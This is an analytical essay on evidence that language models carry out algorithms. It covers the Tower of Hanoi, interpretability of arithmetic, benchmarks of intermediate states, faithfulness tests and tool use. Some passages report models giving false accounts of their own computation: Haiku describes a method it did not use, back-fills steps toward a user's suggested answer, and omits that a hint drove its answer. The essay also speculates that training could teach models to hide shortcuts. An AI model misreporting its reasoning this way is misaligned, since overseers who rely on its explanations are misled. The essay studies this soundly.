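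Correct output is better evidence against lookup when the tester could have chosen from a very large number of inputs. Nobody could build the conversation machine because its list would be too long, but a lookup table for the Tower of Hanoi would be tiny. The revised Apple study stops at twelve disks, and the solutions for every size from one to twelve disks contain only 8,178 moves. A program that stored those solutions would get a perfect score without working out any moves. By contrast, there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds such numbers can't have memorised all the answers.

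*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. Testing with more disks would certainly expose the Hanoi table, since it has no answer for thirteen. But the recursion, Olive's rule and the binary rule give the same moves at every size, so even an endless series of correct lists couldn't show which of them a model had used.

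### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Their method breaks the network's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the text, and estimates how much each feature contributes to other features and to the answer.

For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that run in parallel. On one path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. The paths then combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

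The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

An experiment on a different text confirmed that the last-digit path affects the model's output. The same feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so it should be 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

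The model's account of its method was therefore false, and a reader who relied on it would have been wrong about claim (4). But the model gave this account after it had answered in a single word. It might have used the carried 1 if it had written it down before answering. The case shows that a description is poor evidence of the computation, but leaves open whether written working has an effect.

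### Looking for algorithms inside models

Haiku's way of adding may be fairly typical of models that answer without writing out steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on arithmetic problems with small numbers. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the models' correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Together with neurons that respond to other patterns, it makes 158 the most probable answer.

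Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and classify 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics. They counted a neuron as a heuristic if the sums that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the sums that fit the heuristic's pattern, so some of these neurons may do more than their label describes.

Models may use much of the same machinery for arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, ordinary text or Python. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a study by Naganna and colleagues from the same year, which found neurons that models use for all three. A correct Python calculation is therefore no sign that the network has switched to something like a Python interpreter.

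Some networks learn an algorithm that people can write down. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add the angles. Other researchers found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task, so different processes can produce identical outputs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also cites work that identifies which of two algorithms a language model has learned for combining a series of shuffles.

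Reasoning models are harder to study. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, knows of no work showing that one uses a conventional algorithm. Dalton looked for the carried 1 in versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from different stages of training. Using simple classifiers called probes, Dalton could tell from the network's internal activity whether a column of a sum received a carry.

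If the network used this information as the school method does, changing the carry from 0 to 1 should raise that column's digit by one. Dalton chose sums in which nothing else should change and tried two ways of altering the network's activity, each on 64 pairs of sums. One method gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained version, and the other never did. Either the network doesn't use the carry in this way, or it stores the carry in a form that these methods can't alter cleanly.

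Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clearer example of information that a network contains but doesn't use as expected. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N when it is written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base they hadn't seen. Probes could also read B^D and N / B^D almost perfectly from the network's activity at D's position in the prompt. These results could mean that the network calculates these quantities in turn and passes the result on.

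To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions received from that place with information from another problem. When the other problem had a different N or B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient had. When it had a different D, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions were getting D from that place, not the quotient. Probes also recovered much of the same information from untrained networks. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence for claim (4) unless changing the quantity also changes the answer as predicted.

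### Right outputs and wrong intermediate states

Most testers can't look inside a model, but they can check the intermediate states it writes as well as its final answer. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 carry out textbook algorithms and write every step. Although they scored only the last line, they concluded that GPT-4 could carry out the algorithms effectively unless the arithmetic was heavy.

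In one of their examples, GPT-4 has to find 18 in an ordered list of nine numbers by binary search, which checks the middle number and discards the half that can't contain the target. GPT-4 checks 13, 15, 17 and then 18, as the algorithm requires. But 18 is the last number in the list, so a model that wrote nonsense steps and then gave the last number would have received the same score.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict both a program's output and its intermediate states. It has 255 programs that solve 60 problems in different ways, and 243 questions about intermediate states, such as the value of a variable during the second pass through a loop. When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted every output of every version of a program for 84.62% of the problems, but answered only 18.96% of the questions about intermediate states correctly. Gao and colleagues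 call this "superficial execution". When the prompt asked for step-by-step execution, the scores rose to 87.91% and 64.93%.

The table shows results for six of the eight models. The output columns use a more lenient score that gives partial credit when a model succeeds on only some versions of a program.

| Model | Outputs, direct | States, direct | Outputs, step by step | States, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
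| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 19.0% | 96.8% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 95.7% | 9.7% | 94.7% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.8% | 27.7% | 88.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 89.8% | 62.4% | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.2% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 63.0% |

Superficial execution may not fully explain the low scores. When answering directly, Claude 3.7 predicted outputs much less accurately than o3 but answered six times as many questions about states correctly. It would be strange if o3 were that much worse at following a program, so it may have misunderstood the questions or answered in the wrong form.

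With written steps, all six models scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate states, although they differ a lot in strength. This suggests some of the questions are faulty. Gao and colleagues modeled the rest of the questions on samples, one of which asks for a running total after the program stops partway through the row 10, −1, 5. The official answer is 16 because an earlier row contributed 6, but the question doesn't mention that row. Five experts checked the final questions but may have missed some problems of this kind. The strict scores are also all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a set of 60 problems.

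A wrong answer about an intermediate state also doesn't prove that the model predicted the output without computing that state. The benchmark asks about outputs and states separately, so the model may have worked through the program properly only when asked for the output. The gap between accuracy on outputs and on states is probably real, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on states in the October benchmark, even with written reasoning. A right output alone is therefore weaker evidence for claim (3) than a right output with right states.

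### Steps that did not produce the answer

Even when every written state is correct, the model may not have used them to reach its answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three small models multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication and changing a written state partway through. For 47 × 36, the model should write 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. If the researchers change 282 to 287 before the model writes the sum, a model that adds the written numbers will write 1,697, but one that has recalled the product will still write 1,692.

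Hong and colleagues changed the two numbers one at a time, by up to 9 in either direction. They counted the model as using its steps if either change shifted the sum by exactly the same amount. They then trained a probe to predict the result from the network's internal activity and applied it to new problems. They also checked whether the working was coherent, meaning that the two written numbers added up to the written answer.

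| Model | Coherent, steps used | Coherent, steps not used | Incoherent, steps used | Incoherent, steps not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 53.7% |

When Qwen3's written steps were coherent, its answer still did not come from them 29% of the time. Based on these figures, the likelihood ratio for coherent steps as evidence that the model used them is about 1.3 for Qwen3, 2.3 for Gemma2 and 2.5 for Llama3.1. Seeing coherent steps should therefore raise a 50% estimate that the model used them to only 56% to 71%, depending on the model.

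The test may underestimate how often models use their steps. A model that noticed the false 287 and corrected it would count as not using its steps, although a careful person would also check a suspicious number. The probe was also wrong in 9% to 17% of cases, depending on the task. And recall is easy to find in two-digit multiplication, because there are only 8,100 such problems to memorize.

Models can also work backwards from an answer to write coherent steps. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked it out and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The researchers traced this to the 4 in the prompt and the coming multiplication by 5, since 4 / 5 = 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match it. On a similar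 problem that needed the square root of 64, Haiku always got 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. Hong and colleagues found that when the hint led Llama3.1 and Gemma2 to their answers, their reasoning acknowledged it only 28.6% and 23.1% of the time, respectively. Qwen3 rarely followed the hint.

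Training can make reasoning more faithful. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for accuracy and for agreement between their reasoning and what the probes detected. On multiplication, the models then used their written steps more often. On the hint test, they kept using the hint but mentioned it more often.

A different reward could have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut. The model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them, and someone who judged it by its reasoning alone would think it had improved. One model's omission rate therefore isn't a good guide to another's, or even to the same model's after more training.

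### When the steps must have done some work

The best reason to trust written steps is that a model sometimes can't reach the answer without them. A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Without written steps, if each calculation depends on the one before, a model with 80 layers can do only as many as fit in those layers.

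Each token the model generates lengthens the chain, because the token depends on the top layer's output and then enters at the bottom layer. Adding a row of dots to the prompt wouldn't lengthen it, because the dots go through the same 80 layers in parallel. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes written steps as a way around the limit on a single pass, because the model can put intermediate results in the text instead of keeping them all in its internal activity.

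Suppose a task requires more dependent steps than a model can perform in one pass, and the model writes correct steps and reaches the right answer. If we can rule out recall and luck, the model must have used the text for some of the computation, so critics who say that written reasoning is only decoration are wrong about such a case.

It is often hard to show how many sequential steps a task requires, because a program may use more than necessary. Adding 128 numbers one after another takes 127 additions, each of which needs the previous total. But adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only seven rounds. The steps in Rahmani's variable-shuffling programs can be grouped the same way, since two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. An associative scan, one of the two algorithms that researchers have looked for in language models, works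 by grouping steps like this.

The Tower of Hanoi has an even better shortcut. Number the disks from the smallest. After k moves of the standard solution, disk i has moved

⌊(k + 2^(i−1)) / 2^i⌋

times, and each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction. After five moves with three disks, for instance, the disks have moved three times, once and once. So anyone can find the position after move 200 without working through the first 199 moves. A correct list of 255 moves could in principle come from 255 separate calculations, and the argument from serial steps doesn't show that the model derived each position from the one before. A procedure that scrambles a number at every step, like those in cryptography, would suit the argument better because some of these have no known shortcut.

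Testers can also measure what a particular model can do without writing. Models did far better with written reasoning than without it on both Sinha and colleagues' running totals and the October benchmark. This is good evidence that the writing contributes to the result, though nobody has proved that the tasks require it. Testers need to repeat the comparison for each new model, because a stronger one may do in a single pass what an older one had to work out in writing.

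Such a comparison can't show which parts of the text mattered. Dalton tested this by preventing Olmo-3 from attending to parts of its own working while it continued a sum. Hiding the statement in which it used a carry changed the relevant digit no more often than hiding a random statement. But when Dalton also hid the statement just before it, which usually worked out the carry, the fully trained version made more errors than when two random statements were hidden. The model could apparently recover the carry from either place. Hiding both also disrupted other digits, so the missing carry may not explain all the errors.

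If the model did compute its answer through the written steps, that supports claim (3) but is little evidence of how the network got from one step to the next. A pupil who recalls 6 × 9 = 54 from memory while doing long multiplication on paper is still carrying out long multiplication. Similarly, a model can execute a procedure even if it uses a bag of heuristics for the arithmetic within each step. Claim (4) would then be true of the sequence of written states but not of the computation between them.

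### Ranking the evidence

These results suggest a ranking of the evidence that a model carried out a procedure, from weakest to strongest:

1. A description of the method comes last. Haiku described the school method after adding in a different way, and a model can learn such descriptions from text without using the method at all.

2. A correct final answer is better, because the model at least had to solve the problem somehow. It can rule out a lookup table if there are enough possible inputs, but usually leaves several other methods open, including guesses and shortcuts.

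3. Correct intermediate states rule out many of those shortcuts, provided someone checks every state. Panda and colleagues found that many complete-looking workings contained errors. Even correct states may play no part in the answer, as with the products that Qwen3 recalled, or may come from working backwards.

4. Altering a written state and seeing whether the later steps follow is stronger, because it tests whether the model uses what it has written. It can also separate procedures that normally give the same output. After three moves of the three-disk Hanoi solution, the two smaller disks are on peg 1, and the largest goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Suppose a tester changes the record so that the smaller disks are on peg 2. A model reciting the list, or using the binary rule, would still move the largest disk to peg 2, which is now illegal. A model using Olive's rule would move it to peg 1.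 If the later steps follow the change, this is good evidence for claim (3). If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error or found the original information elsewhere in the text.

5. Internal measurement can be the strongest evidence, and claim (4) can't be established without it, but only if researchers change what they measure and the model's behaviour changes as the procedure predicts. Darade and Thorat's experiment passes this standard for one route through a small network. A probe alone ranks no higher than a correct intermediate state, because it shows that information is present without showing that the network uses it.

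## Who does the reasoning when a computer runs the program

A model that can send code to a computer doesn't need to carry out a long procedure itself. Lawsen's test ended once the model had written the function, but with tool use the computer can also run it, and the user can get a complete and correct list of moves that the model and the computer produced together.

### One run with fifteen disks

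Suppose a user asks for the solution for 15 disks. The model writes the five-line function and a line that calls it with the right pegs, `hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)`. The Python interpreter, the software that runs the code, then makes 65,535 calls to the function. Of these, 32,767 print a move, and the other 32,768 do nothing because they are for a stack of zero disks. The interpreter also keeps track of the open calls, of which there are as many as 16 at once.

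The printed list would be very long, so a sensible model would have the program save it to a file, and would read only a short report, such as the number of moves and the final position. If the model had to copy the whole list into its answer, it could make new mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did with sums in *AI-rithmetic*.

The model deserves credit for choosing to write a program, writing it correctly and calling it with the right pegs, though less if it recalled the function from training. The computer worked out the moves. The run confirms that the function works, which adds a little support for claim (1), that the model knows the procedure. The run is no evidence for claim (2), that the model can execute the procedure unaided. Claim (3), that the model did execute it, is false. Claim (4) is true of the interpreter, which keeps a record of pending calls, but the run is not evidence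 of what form the network's computation takes.

### Tools on the Apple puzzles

Song and colleagues tested two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning counterparts on all four Apple puzzles. In Blocks World, the one not yet described here, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top blocks. Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13. Without tools, none of them solved the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. When they wrote Python programs and an interpreter ran them, each model got the same score at all six sizes:

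| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping | River Crossing | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 5/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Qwen 3 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |

The identical scores suggest that each attempt produced one program, which worked either at every size or at none. If so, each score reflects five programs, not thirty independent attempts.

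On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did better because an interpreter ran their code. In another condition, they wrote code and worked through it themselves, and all of them still failed from nine disks on. The same happened when they could spread the answer over up to five turns and keep notes between turns, so the extra space did not solve the problem.

The same interpreter ran every Blocks World program, and an interpreter runs a wrong program as accurately as a right one, so the differences in results came from the models. The reasoning models' programs always worked, while those of V3 and Qwen 3 usually failed. With three blocks, V3 and Qwen 3 did worse with code than without it, with V3 falling from 4/5 to 1/5 and Qwen 3 from 5/5 to 2/5.

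R1's success on River Crossing is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted invalid answers. The zero scores on Checker Jumping are also odd. With three checkers of each colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple search program would find the solution almost instantly. Song and colleagues conclude that this puzzle is still too hard for the models, but the models may just have misread a rule or printed the moves in the wrong format.

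### Functions that no model could recall

The Hanoi function is famous enough for a model to recall. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided this problem by generating functions at random and asking models to work out their parts from examples.

Each function takes a row of switches and 12 bits. Each term in the function has its own switch and uses three of the 12 bits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and its three bits are all 1. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gave a model the earlier terms and 32 inputs with their outputs, and asked which three bits the next term uses. There are 220 possible choices, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

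A smaller example, with four bits and two bits per term, shows how to find the answer. Suppose the first term uses bits 2 and 3, and the second term's switch is always on. In one row, the first switch is on, the bits are 0111, and the output is 0. The first term is 1, so the second must also be 1, or the total would be odd. Both of its bits must then be among bits 2, 3 and 4. In another row, the first switch is off, the bits are 1101, and the output is 1. The second term must again be 1, so its bits are among bits 1, 2 and 4. Only bits 2 and 4 fit both rows.

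The method stays the same as the number of known terms grows, but it takes more work. With 255 known terms, about half of them switched on in any row, the model has to evaluate around 4,000 terms before it can identify the next one. Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models with high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
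|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/50 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code came from overloaded servers, not wrong answers.

The accuracy of small Qwen3 models collapsed sooner, by the time there were 31 known terms. With code, the two reasoning versions stayed accurate, although the smaller one often had to run and revise its program several times. The two non-reasoning versions improved with code but still became less accurate as the number of terms grew.

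In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked a small reasoning model for the next term after it had used code to find one, but didn't let it run any more code. The working program and its output stayed in the conversation. Neither of the two models tested got more than 0.4% right in 500 trials each, even with three chances to revise, which is no better than guessing. Having a correct program in the conversation did not enable these models to execute it. A test with fewer known terms, where the models sometimes succeed on their own, might have revealed a smaller benefit.

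*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a theoretical paper about tool users in general, defines competence as what a user can still do once the tool is gone. By that definition, the interpreter extended what these models could do but gave them no competence at this depth.

The terms are random, so a model can't have recalled the answers. The successes with code are therefore good evidence that the models wrote programs suited to the task. They are weaker evidence of an original method, because the program needs only familiar operations and could try all 220 choices. The same program also works for any number of terms, so the 49 successes aren't separate discoveries.

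Without tools, Sol was right every time with 15 known terms, so it evidently had a method and could carry it out on a short case. Its accuracy collapsed at 127 terms, apparently because it failed to carry out the method at that length rather than because it lacked one.

### Three readings of success with code

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse on the Apple puzzles to an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but lacked the means to act. They cite chats in which o4-mini, without tools, failed River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three. In some, it concluded that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". That conclusion is a mistake in reasoning, whereas failing to complete a long search may be a problem of execution. Having an interpreter did not always prevent failure, since GPT-4o used one to run a wrong method for 20 pairs.

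In the rebuttal that Willison linked to, Marcus counts success with code as a win for neurosymbolic AI. That fairly describes the whole system. But V3 and R1 had the same Python interpreter on Blocks World, so the interpreter can't explain why R1's programs always worked and V3's usually didn't.

Shojaee and colleagues write that access to tools makes models more helpful and raises their scores but "does not improve their reasoning". This is true in the sense that running a program doesn't change the network that wrote it. But a tool can reveal reasoning without improving it. If two models have the same interpreter and only one writes programs that work, the difference in their scores is evidence about the models.

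*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that models with an interpreter use code to explore a problem and test hypotheses as well as to delegate calculations, and that they learn approaches that would take far too many tokens to work through in text. If so, the computer's output also affects what the model does next, as when o4-mini's simulation of River Crossing led it to abandon its first method.

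These readings conflict less than they seem to, because each explains a different comparison. When the same model succeeds with an interpreter and fails without one, the interpreter explains the difference. When two models have the same interpreter and only one succeeds, the difference comes from the models. Neither comparison shows how to divide credit for a single success, because success requires both a working program and a machine to run it.

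### The extended mind

We could also credit the reasoning to the model and the computer together. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned 90 degrees, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits.

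Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes just as quickly. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button. In general, they think that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should call it cognitive when it happens outside. They write that using the world in this way "demands spread of epistemic credit".

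"The Extended Mind" applies the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address much as other people remember it. The notebook counts as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and automatically trusts it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* applies this idea to language models and notes that a larger system may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. If a network kept track of all 16 open Hanoi calls internally, we would count that as part of solving the puzzle. By Clark and Chalmers's principle, we should also count it when an interpreter keeps track of them. Claims (2) and (3) would then be true of the model and interpreter together, at least if the interpreter is reliably available, but would remain unsupported or false of the model alone.

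Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a thing can interact closely with a thinker without being part of the thinking. Their example is that nerves make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. They ridicule the opposite view by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, to which the supposed answer is that it "was coupled to the mathematician". They think cognition requires states with meaning of their own, not meaning that people assign by convention, as we do with words and road signs.

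Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that Adams and Aizawa's objections don't undermine the argument for the extended mind. Their pencil example does show that close interaction with a thinker isn't enough to make an object part of the thinking. But their requirement that cognitive states have meaning of their own doesn't clearly separate a language model from the Python interpreter that runs its program. The numbers in the program mean pegs and disks only because people use them that way, and a critic could say something similar about the model's words. Someone who wants to credit the model and not the interpreter needs a reason to think that the network's states have meaning of their own.

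Even if the system as a whole does the thinking, its parts may not deserve equal credit. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, describes a prominent view in which a person deserves credit for a true belief if they reached it by correctly applying their own cognitive abilities. Sabinus was a rich Roman who, according to Seneca, bought slaves who knew Homer and other poets by heart and considered their knowledge his own. Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues that when people think with artifacts, the artifact may be the main reason they succeed, so they deserve little or no credit.

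The interpreter is the main reason the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk puzzle contain no slips. But the moves solve the puzzle only because the program is correct, and the model supplied the program. Unless the model merely recalled the function, it did more than Sabinus, who only bought the people who did the learning.

### When to test the system and when to test the model

Someone who only wants a correct list of moves should test the whole system with the tools it will have when it is used. The scores without tools would badly underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the random functions. Khan and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools, which makes sense because the two results measure different things. Clark and Chalmers also grant that the set of resources a thinker can take anywhere is "of interest in its own right".

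A model's ability to work without tools matters when a tool may be unavailable, as it was for four of Sol's requests, and when a procedure requires judgement at every step, since Python can't run the whole procedure. A perfect score on the Tower of Hanoi with an interpreter is little evidence that a model could follow 200 steps that each require judgement.

The model's own abilities also matter when its program might be wrong, because it may have to find the mistake itself. A short run is often enough to reveal the mistake. A model that checks its Hanoi function by hand on three disks has to get only seven moves right, compared with 32,767 for fifteen disks. Sol's results on the random functions show that a model can be reliable on short runs even when long ones are far beyond its ability.
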